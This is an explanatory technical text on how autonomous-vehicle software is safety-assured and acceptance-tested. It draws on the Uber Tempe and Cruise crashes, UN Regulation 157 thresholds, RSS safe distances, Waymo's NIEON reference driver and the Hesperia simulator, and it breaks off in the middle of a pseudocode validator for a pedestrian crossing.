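# Safety Assurance and Acceptance Testing of Autonomous-Vehicle Software

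## What acceptance testing of a driving system has to show

Software drives some cars and helps people drive many more. It uses data from cameras, radar and other sensors to identify what is on the road, then steers, accelerates or brakes. Safety assurance is the work of giving manufacturers, regulators and the public good grounds to believe the software is safe enough to use. It includes hazard analysis, testing, a written safety argument and monitoring after release. In acceptance testing, which is part of this work, testers run the complete system and judge its behaviour against criteria set in advance.

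Berger and Rumpe (2014) describe an early case in *Engineering Autonomous Driving Software*. Their team built Caroline, a Volkswagen Passat that drove itself in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held on a former air base. The programmers tested their code piece by piece and in simulation. A separate test team then took the fully equipped car into traffic and checked it against the traffic rules, the competition rules and "story cards", which turned those rules into driving missions. DARPA, acting as the customer, had its own tests, which began with a video and a site visit and ended with three test areas. In one area, the car had to find a gap in moving traffic and merge. More than 85 teams entered, 35 reached the test areas and 11 reached the final.

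### From sensor to brake

A driving system is a chain of programs. In Caroline, each module processed the previous module's output and passed the result on. The chain runs from sensors to perception, then to decision, and finally to action through the brakes, steering and throttle. Perception identifies what is around the vehicle and where it is going. In *Automating Acceptance Tests for Sensor- and Actuator-based Systems*, Berger (2010) attributed much of the difficulty of managing software quality to this arrangement, because the whole chain depends on raw sensor data.

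One braking decision that went wrong has an unusually full public record. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had equipped the car with an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. The system was still in development, and a human operator sat at the wheel to oversee it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what each stage of the chain did.

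The car had one lidar (a laser range-finder), eight radars and eleven cameras. Perception software combined their data, tracked each object and classed it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's past positions and a goal typical of its class. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions, and an object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Both of these design rules turned out to matter a great deal. The planner then compared each predicted path with the car's own and changed speed or direction if the two crossed.

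| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response to the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; clear of the car | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still; clear of the car | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still; clear of the car | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still; partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round it |
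| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert to the operator; plan for a gradual slowdown |

Down to 1.5 seconds before impact, every entry in the last column is a reasonable response to the prediction beside it. A car should carry on when a bicycle is travelling along the next lane, and go round a stationary object that sticks out into its own. An engineer who tested the planner alone, using these predictions as its inputs, would have passed it. The mistake occurred upstream of the planner, and by the time it affected the car's behaviour, the car could no longer stop in time. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds and the system's own braking limits (7 m/s² at most, building up by no more than 5 m/s³) shows that at 2.6 seconds the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact and needed about 42 metres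 to stop. At 1.2 seconds it had about 22 metres left and needed about 40.

The last two rows result from a deliberate choice about when the car should brake. Uber worried that false alarms would trigger violent manoeuvres, so in an emergency the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that, it braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber expected the operator to step in, and NTSB investigators concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because of distraction by a cell phone. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's classification changed, and braked to reduce the severity of a crash as well as to avoid one.

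A similar pattern appeared five years later at Cruise, which ran driverless cars in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but still made contact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly registered a collision from the side and tried to pull over, dragging the person forward. The car was meant to pull over after many kinds of collision, but in this case it should have stayed where it was.

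### Who is driving, and where

Besides Uber's ADS, the Volvo in Tempe had factory-installed automatic emergency braking. Unlike the ADS, the braking was driver assistance, meaning that it supported a human who remained responsible for driving. The emergency braking switched off whenever the ADS was on.

The usual way to draw this line is the six-level scale in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which the engineering society revised in September. Level 0 is no automation. At Level 1 the car supports the driver with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver supervises throughout. From Level 3 upwards the feature is an ADS. A Level 3 system drives under defined conditions but needs a human to take over after an alert or an obvious malfunction. A Level 4 system, such as a local driverless taxi, needs no human to keep it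 safe within its conditions, and a Level 5 system would work wherever a human can drive. Many publications still call Levels 2, 3 and 4 "partial", "conditional" and "high" driving automation, the names in SAE's 2021 edition.

The levels describe whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. They also describe the role a person is supposed to have, even if the person is doing something else. SAE (2021) explains in a chart for the public that you are driving when driver support is engaged, even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel. Emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role.

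The SAE scale does not rank systems by quality, and SAE warns that the document is not a safety standard. In the Tempe crash, Volvo's own emergency braking, a less automated system, might well have done better than the system that was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking active, and the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and hit at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it overstates how well the braking would have performed.

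A system's level of automation determines how much of the driving job the tester has to examine. With driver assistance, a driver is supposed to be watching for hazards the software misses, so the test has to cover both the driver and the software. No person has that job in a Level 4 system, so the test has to include what the system does after it misses a hazard.

An ADS below Level 5 works only under stated conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain (ODD). *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online glossary from Newly Possible, says the ODD describes when and where a feature "is specifically designed to function". Uber's Tempe programme allowed driving by day or night on pre-mapped urban and rural routes, at speeds up to 45 mph and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software would not engage off the mapped routes, but the operator was responsible for keeping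 to the weather limits.

An operational design domain (ODD) narrows a safety claim enough to test it. The claim that a car is safe is too broad to test, but a starting point would be to claim that it is safe on certain mapped streets, at up to 45 mph, in dry weather or light rain. The ODD also commits the developer to handling everything that ordinarily happens within those limits. On city streets at night, that includes people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's design made no allowance for them.

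### Building it right and building the right thing

Engineers distinguish between verification and validation. ISO 9000, the quality management standard, defines both terms, and the US standards institute NIST reprints the definitions in its glossary. *Verification* is confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements. *Validation* is confirmation that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. In SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, verification shows that "the system was built right" (*Verification (glossary)*) and validation shows that "the right system was built" (*Validation (glossary)*).

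The Tempe crash shows the difference between verification and validation. The software held back its braking for one second, then did not brake hard because it could no longer prevent the collision. Its design required both behaviors, so it would have passed a verification test of either rule. Validation would have required judging whether a car with those rules should be on a public road at night, with one person on board to catch its mistakes.

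Acceptance testing is mostly validation. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines it as formal testing, with respect to users' needs and requirements, of whether a system satisfies its acceptance criteria. A system must meet these criteria before a user, a customer or another authorised body will accept it. For a car, the authorised body may be a regulator, and some of the people with the most at stake, such as pedestrians, are not customers.

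A unit test checks one piece of code against a statement of what that piece should do. For Uber's path predictor, a unit test might supply an object newly classed as "other" and check that the predictor returns "standing still". The code would pass because that is the specified answer. An acceptance test of the same car would instead set up a road scene: night, a dry surface, 45 mph, and a person wheeling a bicycle across the lanes with no crosswalk nearby. The car would pass if it avoided the person, regardless of which module was responsible.

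Developers need both unit tests and acceptance tests. A failed unit test shows roughly where the fault is, while a failed acceptance test often shows only that something in the chain is wrong. But unit tests cannot replace acceptance tests, however many there are. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021), which draws on 45 papers, a focus group and interviews with practitioners, concludes that unit tests, component tests and code review are inadequate for systems with learned parts, whose behaviour depends on data as well as code.

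### Broken parts and inadequate designs

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers dangers that arise when something in the car fails. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a part fail, as when a lidar unit stops working in traffic. Engineers rate the resulting hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how much of the time the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how likely a driver is to prevent it. A hazard with the worst rating on all three scales falls into class D, the strictest, and each step down on one scale generally lowers the class by one. With no driver in the car, the third rating must be the worst. The usual defences are spare components and self-monitoring. Uber's system, for example, responded to a sensor error by disengaging and sounding an alert.

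Nothing triggered that defence in Tempe, because the system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. The radar detected the pedestrian at about 110 metres. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards like this, which arise even though nothing has failed. The standard calls their cause a functional insufficiency, meaning that either the specification leaves something out or the equipment and software do not perform well enough for the situation. Uber's system did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which is a gap in the specification. It also kept switching its classification of the pedestrian between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", which looks more like inadequate performance.

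ISO 21448 covers driving automation at SAE Levels 1 to 5, as well as functions outside that scale, such as emergency braking. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate abuse, cybersecurity and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. One clause describes a "sense-plan-act" model, which is another name for the chain from sensor to brake. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

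The two standards overlap on software, because ISO 26262 also covers systematic failures, including coding mistakes. Cruise's recall report identifies no broken part, but it leaves unclear whether the collision software departed from its design or followed a poor one. The distinction between faults and functional insufficiencies is still useful to testers. A tester can cause a fault, for example by unplugging the lidar, and see whether the system copes, but has to find the situation that exposes a functional insufficiency.

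### Why a pass is hard to interpret

Finding those situations is hard because nobody can list everything that happens in traffic. Berger and Rumpe estimated that a single junction test with real cars took at least 15 minutes and several people. If ten features describe a junction, such as the speed of the crossing car, the light and a parked van, and each can take five values, that one junction has nearly ten million combinations. Testing them all at 15 minutes each would take about 280 years around the clock.

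Learned functions are also difficult to test. Developers train perception software on examples, and testers cannot check it against a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, because none exists.

Serious crashes are too rare to show up in a short trial. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route there about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if each trip was a full circuit. Cruise estimated that its collision software could contribute to another crash with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A trial as long as Uber's would have had at most about a 5 per cent chance of encountering that problem even once.

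Engineers therefore start by setting pass and fail criteria. They then move into simulation, where they automate the tests, choose the scenarios and check that they can trust the simulator. Next, they test perception, driver assistance on the track, and the whole system on the road. The developer then assembles the evidence into a safety case for approval. After release, the developer monitors the fleet and re-tests every change.

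## Setting the pass and fail criteria

A validator is a program that monitors a test run and checks whether the car passed. It compares numbers, so engineers have to turn a broad goal such as "drives safely" into something the program can measure, and then choose the value that separates a pass from a fail.

### From hazard to threshold

UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway at up to 130 km/h. Amendment 4 of the regulation, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains a goal, a requirement and a threshold for cut-ins, in which a slower car moves into the automated car's lane.

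Engineers begin with hazard analysis, working out what could go wrong, in what situation and how badly. Here the hazard is that the automated car slows too late and hits the slower one. Cut-ins are common, a crash at motorway speed can kill, and a person who has stopped watching the road is unlikely to prevent it. The cause could be a fault, such as a failed radar, or a functional insufficiency, such as software that recognises lane changes late.

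The next step is to set a safety goal. Under the regulation, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A validator cannot check this directly because it cannot determine which collisions were preventable.

A measurable requirement limits the goal to specified conditions. For example, the system must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if that vehicle holds a steady speed lower than the automated vehicle's and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the outside of its front tyre was 0.3 metres past the lane marking.

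The last step is the threshold, which in this case is a time to collision (TTC): the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. The system must avoid the crash whenever, at the reference moment,

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. The first term is the distance needed to brake at 6 m/s², expressed as a time, and the second in effect leaves about a third of a second to react. If the automated car is doing 100 km/h and the other car 70 km/h, v is 8.33 m/s and the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. A program can check that. It logs the gap at the reference moment, and if the gap was longer than 8.7 metres and the cars still touched, the run fails.

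The requirement does not cover a car that cuts in and then brakes, because it applies only to cars that hold their speed. A crash with such a car might well be foreseeable and preventable, so a system that meets the threshold has met only part of the goal.

### Collisions, near misses and traffic rules

The simplest criterion is that the car hits nothing. Everyone understands it and a simulator can check it exactly, but it ignores how narrowly the car avoided a collision or how fast it was going when it hit something. A car that misses a cyclist by five centimetres passes, while a car that brakes from 100 km/h to 5 km/h before touching the one ahead gets the same fail as one that never braked. In *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles*, Knauss, Schröder and colleagues (2017) consulted 26 practitioners and researchers, who named the speed at impact as a measure of success alongside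 avoiding the collision.

The value of a no-collision verdict also depends on the scenario, which is the description of the road and other road users that testers use to set up a run. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors. False rejection happens when the scenario is impossible to pass, for example because another car swerves across too late for any braking to prevent a crash. False acceptance happens when the scenario is too easy. For example, if a car reaches a green light at a speed that carries it straight through, both a careful system and a reckless one will pass.

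Testers use surrogate measures to grade runs in which nobody crashes. A common one is time to collision (TTC). Near misses are far more frequent than crashes, so a short trial yields plenty of data. However, TTC assumes that both vehicles will keep their present speeds. If two cars travel five metres apart at 100 km/h, their TTC is infinite because the gap isn't closing, but the rear driver has almost no chance of avoiding a collision if the front car brakes hard. Time headway, which is the gap divided by the rear car's speed, reveals this danger because it is only 0.18 seconds.

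The same TTC can also require very different braking. With two seconds left and no reaction delay, a car closing at 30 km/h avoids contact by braking at a gentle 2.1 m/s². A car closing at 100 km/h needs 6.9 m/s², which is about the most that Uber's system in Tempe could command. A single TTC limit for all speeds will be too strict for the slower car or too lax for the faster one.

Traffic rules cover more than collisions, since a car can run a red light without hitting anyone. To check rules automatically, engineers can write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language that applies words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to measured quantities. Regulation 157 has a lane-change rule that suits this treatment. In simplified form, the automated car must not force a car approaching from behind to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap must never be shorter than the distance the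 automated car travels in one second. As a formula, that becomes:

always (braking of rear car ≤ 3 m/s² and gap ≥ own speed × 1 s)

A validator can return a yes or no, or it can calculate a robustness value, which measures how far the run was from breaking the rule. For a single comparison, this is the margin to the limit. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin at any moment of the run, and "eventually" takes the largest. A positive result is a pass and a negative one is a fail. If the rear car's hardest braking was 2.4 m/s², the braking margin is 0.6. If the automated car was travelling at 90 km/h and the gap never fell below 29 metres, the gap margin is 4. The robustness of the run is the smaller of the two, 0.6.

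The number is useful because it shows which passes were close, but it mixes units. In the example above, braking looks like the tighter constraint only because the program compared metres with metres per second squared. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.20 for braking and 0.16 for the gap, which makes the gap the tighter constraint. Engineers have to choose how to scale the margins, and their choice affects which runs they investigate.

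The law itself is harder to turn into test criteria because some of its terms are vague and its rules have exceptions. Regulation 157 also requires the car to complete a lane change "without undue delay", and someone has to decide how many seconds that means. A formula that forbids crossing a lane marking would fail a car that crosses one to make room for an ambulance, even though the regulation permits this.

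### Safe distance and overall risk

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, replaces vague duties of care with distances. For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed and u the front car's. The formula describes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at B. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and accelerates at a during that time, then brakes at b until it stops. The first two terms are the distance it covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

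For the same two cars, at 100 and 70 km/h, with ρ = 0.75 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 7 m/s², the RSS safe gap is about 66 metres, compared with 8.7 metres for the UN threshold. The RSS gap is larger because it leaves enough room to avoid a crash if the other car makes an emergency stop, while the UN threshold marks the point at which a crash becomes hard to avoid if the other car holds its speed. Under RSS, if a car cuts in at 20 metres, its driver is responsible for the dangerous gap, and the automated car must brake until the gap is safe again.

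RSS is open to inspection, and a validator can apply it at every instant without needing a crash to occur. However, the safe gap it gives depends heavily on its parameters. Assuming that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 6 raises the gap from 66 metres to 102. Parameters that require a large gap make the car hard to use in dense traffic, where other drivers will keep filling the space in front of it.

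Another criterion is whether the system causes less harm overall than human drivers do, regardless of how it handles individual situations. This is probably closest to what the public wants to know, and it gives the system credit for avoiding conflicts altogether. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out two difficulties. Human crash statistics include people who were drunk, drowsy or on the phone, so matching them is a low bar. Serious crashes are also too rare for a developer to make the comparison before release.

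### The careful driver in Regulation 157

Testers can set a pass criterion without waiting for crash statistics by using a reference driver, a simulated human placed in the same situation as the automated system. If the simulated human would have avoided the crash, the system must avoid it too. How strict this criterion is depends on the human they simulate. The UN's 2026 rules for automated driving also contain a human-driver standard.

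An annex to Regulation 157 offers two models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance for deciding which crashes are preventable. In the first model, timing starts when the other car's centre strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). The annex treats a time to collision (TTC) below two seconds as dangerous.

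For the car at 100 km/h and the one at 70 km/h, the gap shrinks by 9.6 metres during the first 1.15 seconds. It shrinks by another 4.5 metres while the brakes build up, and the closing speed falls to 6.1 m/s. Full braking then brings the closing speed to zero over a further 2.4 metres. The model driver therefore needs a gap of 16.5 metres at the start of the 1.15 seconds, which is a TTC of 1.99 seconds. If the gap is one metre shorter, the cars touch at a closing speed of about 14 km/h. The annex also lists 0.85 g for the period after the two cars fully overlap, but using that figure throughout would shorten the required gap by only 0.4 metres.

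The delay matters much more. Each extra tenth of a second adds 0.83 metres:

| Delay after perceiving the risk | Gap needed | TTC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 s | 14.5 m | 1.74 s |
| 0.75 s (regulation) | 16.5 m | 1.99 s |
| 1.00 s | 18.6 m | 2.24 s |
| 1.50 s | 22.8 m | 2.74 s |

If a car cuts in at 15.5 metres and the automated system hits it, the crash counts as unpreventable because the regulation's model driver would also have crashed. If the model driver's delay were shortened to half a second, the same crash would count as a failure, even though the system had not changed.

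The gap of 16.5 metres is not directly comparable with the 8.7 metres in the main text of the regulation, which is measured later, when the tyre is over the line. Between the two moments, a car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has to move about 0.7 metres sideways. If it moves sideways at 1 m/s, the 8.7 metres corresponds to a gap of 14.7 metres at the earlier moment, so the main text is stricter than the model driver. At 0.5 m/s, it corresponds to 20.8 metres, so the model driver is stricter.

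In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested whether careful people drive like the two UN models. They used 38 real near-crashes, all cut-ins, from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers. They removed each driver's evasive braking, held the car at constant speed and let each model take over. With no reaction at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

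The fixed-delay driver model reacted in 34 events and braked later than the real driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second across all 34. It crashed in three events in which the real drivers had avoided a crash. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly, and the fixed delay prevented the model from reacting sooner. The sample consisted almost by definition of drivers who avoided crashing, which biases the comparison slightly in their favor, but only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The drivers were not a group of experts either, as two-thirds were under 35. A system that only matches this model could be worse than ordinary attentive drivers at handling abrupt cut-ins.

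The regulation's second model driver projects the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the danger, using a formula very close to the RSS safe distance. In the near-crashes it never collided, but it braked before the real driver in 28 of 38 events, and more than two seconds before in five. Once it braked for a car two lanes away. This behaviour follows from the regulation's formulas. Suppose a slower car is 50 metres ahead in the next lane, 1.6 metres to the side, and drifts towards the automated car's lane at 0.25 m/s. If both cars are 4.5 metres long, the formulas make the model driver brake at 4 m/s², even if the other car is only wandering within its lane.

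### Waymo's attentive driver

People react faster when a situation develops faster, which neither a fixed delay nor a simple distance rule captures. Psychologists model this as evidence accumulating until a person decides. In the standard version, evidence D changes by dD = v dt + σ dW, where v is the average rate at which evidence arrives and σ dW is random noise. The driver acts when D reaches a boundary. A car that swerves into the driver's path produces a high v and an early response. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply such models to traffic. Several comparisons favoured evidence-accumulation models over fixed delays, but these models did not consistently beat other kinds, and researchers had not tested most of them on new data.

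Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, based its reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), on this idea. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo describe a driver who is always sober and always watching the hazard, and acknowledge that no such person exists. To estimate this driver's response time, analysts mark when the surprising event begins and when the danger has become clear. They then put the time between the two into a linear formula fitted to real crashes and near-crashes.

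The model driver then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with deceleration building up twice as fast as the UN driver's, or it brakes and swerves left or right. Testers simulate all three responses and keep the best result, whereas a real driver has to pick one. In the cut-in above, the harder braking alone saves about 1.6 metres, as much as reacting 0.2 seconds sooner would.

The NIEON driver also starts at the same position and speed as the automated car. This isolates the emergency response, which is what Waymo wanted to measure. But if the software approaches a parked van too fast, the reference driver does too, so the comparison does not detect the mistake.

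Waymo tested how demanding the NIEON benchmark was using fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Engineers reconstructed the crashes, and Waymo simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. In 16 cases, the software had to respond urgently to someone else's surprising action. Scanlon and colleagues (2026) report that the software prevented 12 of these crashes and cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, while the NIEON driver prevented 10 and cut the risk by 84 per cent. The software had the lower injury risk in every case. Sixteen simulated events are too few to measure the size of its advantage, but the results suggest that NIEON is a demanding standard, since it prevented most of these crashes, all of which were fatal in reality.

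### A pass criterion in use

Waymo uses this driver as a release criterion in its collision-avoidance testing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company applied the criterion before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover situations in which another road user does something surprising and the car must react at once. They leave out sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately.

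Waymo sorted its scenarios into 35 safety groups by type of conflict and other party, and also into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, the software had to have no more collisions or serious-injury events than the NIEON driver. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the predicted chance of serious injury is at least 5 per cent for crashes between vehicles, 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians, or 10 per cent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo also gave the NIEON driver a faster response in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, which makes those groups harder to pass.

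Testers cannot use a scenario to distinguish good drivers from bad ones if every driver would avoid a collision in it, or if none would. Waymo therefore ran the reference driver with several different response times and checked statistically whether its collision rate changed within each group of scenarios. Where it did not, the testers added scenarios until quick and slow drivers had different collision rates.

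The full set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of them with pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo ran the driving software in simulation, mostly on sensor data recorded on a test track, and repeated about 70 scenarios on a real track as a check. The software met the criterion for both collisions and serious injuries. Kusano and colleagues report this result without the counts for each group, so outsiders can't tell by how much the software passed.

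Waymo is more forthcoming about the coverage of its scenario set. It reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided after someone else's surprising action. The set had no equivalent scenario for 106 of them, many of which involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unusual ways. Waymo added new scenarios, but a quarter is a large share to have missed, and the criterion covers only the situations in the set.

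### How criteria go wrong

If a criterion measures only danger ahead, a car can score well by braking needlessly. A car that copied the regulation's second driver would record excellent TTC values by slowing whenever a neighbouring car drifted, but it would endanger the people behind it. Waymo's collision count excludes impacts that involve only the rear of its car. Kusano and colleagues argue that the reference driver would suffer the same impacts, but their tests also leave out traffic that an emergency stop might affect later. Developers need a second criterion that penalises needless braking, such as a limit on hard braking when no conflict exists. Such a limit can be too strict, as Uber's one-second hold on emergency braking was.

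A collision count can also mislead in the opposite way. One Waymo release had more simulated contacts than its predecessor in a group where pedestrians crossed in front of the car. Testers examined the runs and found that the older version had braked lightly and slipped past the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder and sometimes touched the person. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, since the group still met the criterion. That decision is defensible, but it relied on the testers' examination of the runs, and the score alone would not have justified it.

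Blame rules can excuse crashes that the car could have avoided. In Tempe, the pedestrian was crossing away from a crosswalk, so a validator who asked only who had broken a traffic rule might have cleared the car, even though it still had room to stop 2.6 seconds before impact. Both RSS and Regulation 157 include a duty to avoid a crash when the car can do so without causing another, and a validator has to test that duty separately from fault. Waymo's distinction between the "initiator", who does something surprising, and the "responder" helps because it describes what each party had to do without assigning blame.

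The line between preventable and unpreventable crashes can have the same effect. In the cut-in example, software that starts braking after 0.3 seconds, with the same brakes as the UN model driver, needs only 9.5 metres. A criterion that excuses every crash below 16.5 metres therefore excuses some that this software should have avoided. The regulation's annex states that an automated system may be able to prevent crashes that a human could not.

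Software can pass on average while doing more harm to one group of road users. If a reference driver has 500 collisions with vehicles and 300 with pedestrians and cyclists across a large test set, and the software has 350 and 400, the software passes because its total is lower, 750 against 800, even though it hits a third more pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's separate groups would reveal this, but the same can happen within a group, for example if the software does better with adults and worse with children. Splitting the groups further leaves fewer scenarios in each, so chance affects the results more. Waymo's 37 groups and two measures already make 74 comparisons, and software exactly as good as the reference driver would probably lose a few of them by chance.

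## Automating acceptance tests in simulation

Once engineers have set a pass criterion, they can run acceptance tests unattended. A program sets up the traffic, starts the driving software, applies the criterion and reports the result. It can run every night on every new version of the code. Berger described a method for such tests in a 2010 dissertation at RWTH Aachen University. The method grew out of work on Caroline, the Braunschweig car in the 2007 Urban Challenge. Engineers have since replaced its tools, but the procedure is still worth copying.

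### From story card to road

Every junction test with the real Caroline tied up several other cars and their drivers. Basarke, Berger and Rumpe (2007), in *Software & Systems Engineering Process and Tools*, explain how the team moved much of this work into a simulator. Programmers often write a test before the code it will check, and the team applied the same habit to whole driving manoeuvres, calling it the "simulate first approach". For a car that has to stop for pedestrians at a crossing, it would go like this:

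1. The team writes a story card. Caroline's cards had an identifier, a date and place, an aerial picture, a description of the expected behaviour and a list of what each software module had to do.
2. Testers turn the card into a scenario before anyone writes the driving code. Here, a car approaches at 36 km/h and a pedestrian steps out when it is 30 metres from the stop line. If no existing validator can judge the run, they write one.
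3. They run the new test, which should fail because the car cannot yet do what it asks. All the older tests should still pass.
4. Programmers write the new function in small steps until the test passes.
5. The car completes the virtual drive, along with all the earlier ones.
6. A separate test team loads the same version onto the real car and drives the scenario.
7. If the real drive exposes a bug, the team first adds a virtual test that reproduces it, and only then changes the code.

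The third step exposes any test that passes before the function exists, and so isn't testing that function. Teams in a hurry are tempted to skip this step. The last step adds tests where the software has proved weak and stops old bugs from returning unnoticed.

The simulator could take Caroline across a whole city in a few seconds, so the team could run thousands of tests a night. Each change to the code also triggered the tests, and the programmers got the results by email and on a project website. When something broke, they only had to search the few changes since the last good version.

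Caroline's simulator kept a list of objects and their positions. At each step it advanced the time, moved every object and called the validators before letting the rest of the system continue. At the end, each validator returned a yes or no. The simulator itself could cause failures. In an early version, the virtual car moved in straight lines between points on its planned path, and during short movements it strayed outside the boundaries the planner had set, so the team switched to smooth curves.

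### How Hesperia works

Caroline's simulator had no formal language for scenarios. Its programs exchanged data over one-to-one connections, so giving a new program access to data meant changing the program that sent it. Berger wrote a replacement, Hesperia, from scratch.

In *Hesperia*, Berger and Rumpe describe a scenario language with 36 kinds of element for fixed surroundings, such as roads and lanes, and 20 for things that move. Engineers can write a scenario as text or draw it in an editor. A road user can start moving immediately, when another road user moves, or when something enters a marked area. The last option suits the crossing test, because a pedestrian who started at a fixed time would step out after a fast car had passed and finish crossing before a slow one arrived.

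Hesperia adds a "virtualization layer" to the usual chain of perception, decision and action. This layer takes the steering and braking commands, calculates where the car goes, and generates what its sensors would receive next, which closes the loop from action back to perception. Biermeyer, Templeton and colleagues (2010) explain in *Rapid Integration and Calibration of New Sensors* that developers can close the loop around the whole chain or one part of it. The action software needs only simple inputs. The decision software needs a description of the surroundings, which takes manageable effort to produce, and the perception software needs raw sensor data, which are much harder to generate.

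Hesperia generates laser scanner data on a graphics processor. It turns the scenario into a three-dimensional scene and places a virtual camera where the scanner would sit on the car. It then projects the scanner's line into the scene and produces an image in which a small program on the graphics processor records the distance to the first surface the line hits. Hesperia reads the distances from the image and sends them on in the real scanner's data format. This process does not establish whether the data are close enough to a real scanner's.

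The driving software gets the time from Hesperia, never directly from the operating system, so the same unmodified component can run in the car or in a simulation that is faster or slower than real time. In a model of central Braunschweig with 44,436 triangles, the simulator produced data for three scanners 166 times a second, more than twice the real scanners' rate. Adding detailed ground heights increased the model to 1.2 million triangles and cut the rate to 16 a second, less than a quarter of the real rate. The driving software would have received too little data on an ordinary clock, but with Hesperia's clock a minute of driving would take four or five minutes to simulate.

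Programs in Hesperia broadcast their data to a shared channel. A validator can listen to that channel without changes to the driving software, and it cannot influence the run because it only reads.

### Three validators and a build server

In the summer of 2009, Aachen and the University of California, Berkeley, used Hesperia to develop software that finds its way on a digital map. Berger and Rumpe describe the three validators that judged it:

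- *DestinationReachedReporter* returns true if the car reaches its destination.
- *ShortestRouteChosenReporter* works out the shortest route as a list of waypoints and returns true if the car passes them all.
- *DistanceToRouteReporter* returns true if the car never strays further from a given route than a set limit.

A car can easily satisfy each criterion without driving correctly. It can reach its destination by driving across a lawn, pass every waypoint but take a detour between them, or stay close to the route by remaining parked. Combining the criteria rules out most of these failures, since a parked car doesn't arrive and a car on the lawn is too far from the route. None of the criteria covers other traffic, which was reasonable for testing navigation but would not be for accepting a car.

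The team packaged the validators as ordinary unit tests and ran them under CruiseControl, a continuous integration server that rebuilds and re-tests software whenever someone changes it. The server could repeat the tests with different compiler settings and operating systems. Two test cases produced 12 megabytes of results per run, so the team also needed a program to condense the results into a readable report.

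### A validator for a pedestrian crossing

A validator for the crossing scenario needs only a few lines of code. It checks whether the car stayed behind the stop line while the pedestrian was on the crossing, but only if the car had room to stop when the pedestrian stepped out. The version below assumes a one-second reaction time and braking at 4 m/s².

```
at the start of the run:
    seen = false
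    applies = false
    failed = false

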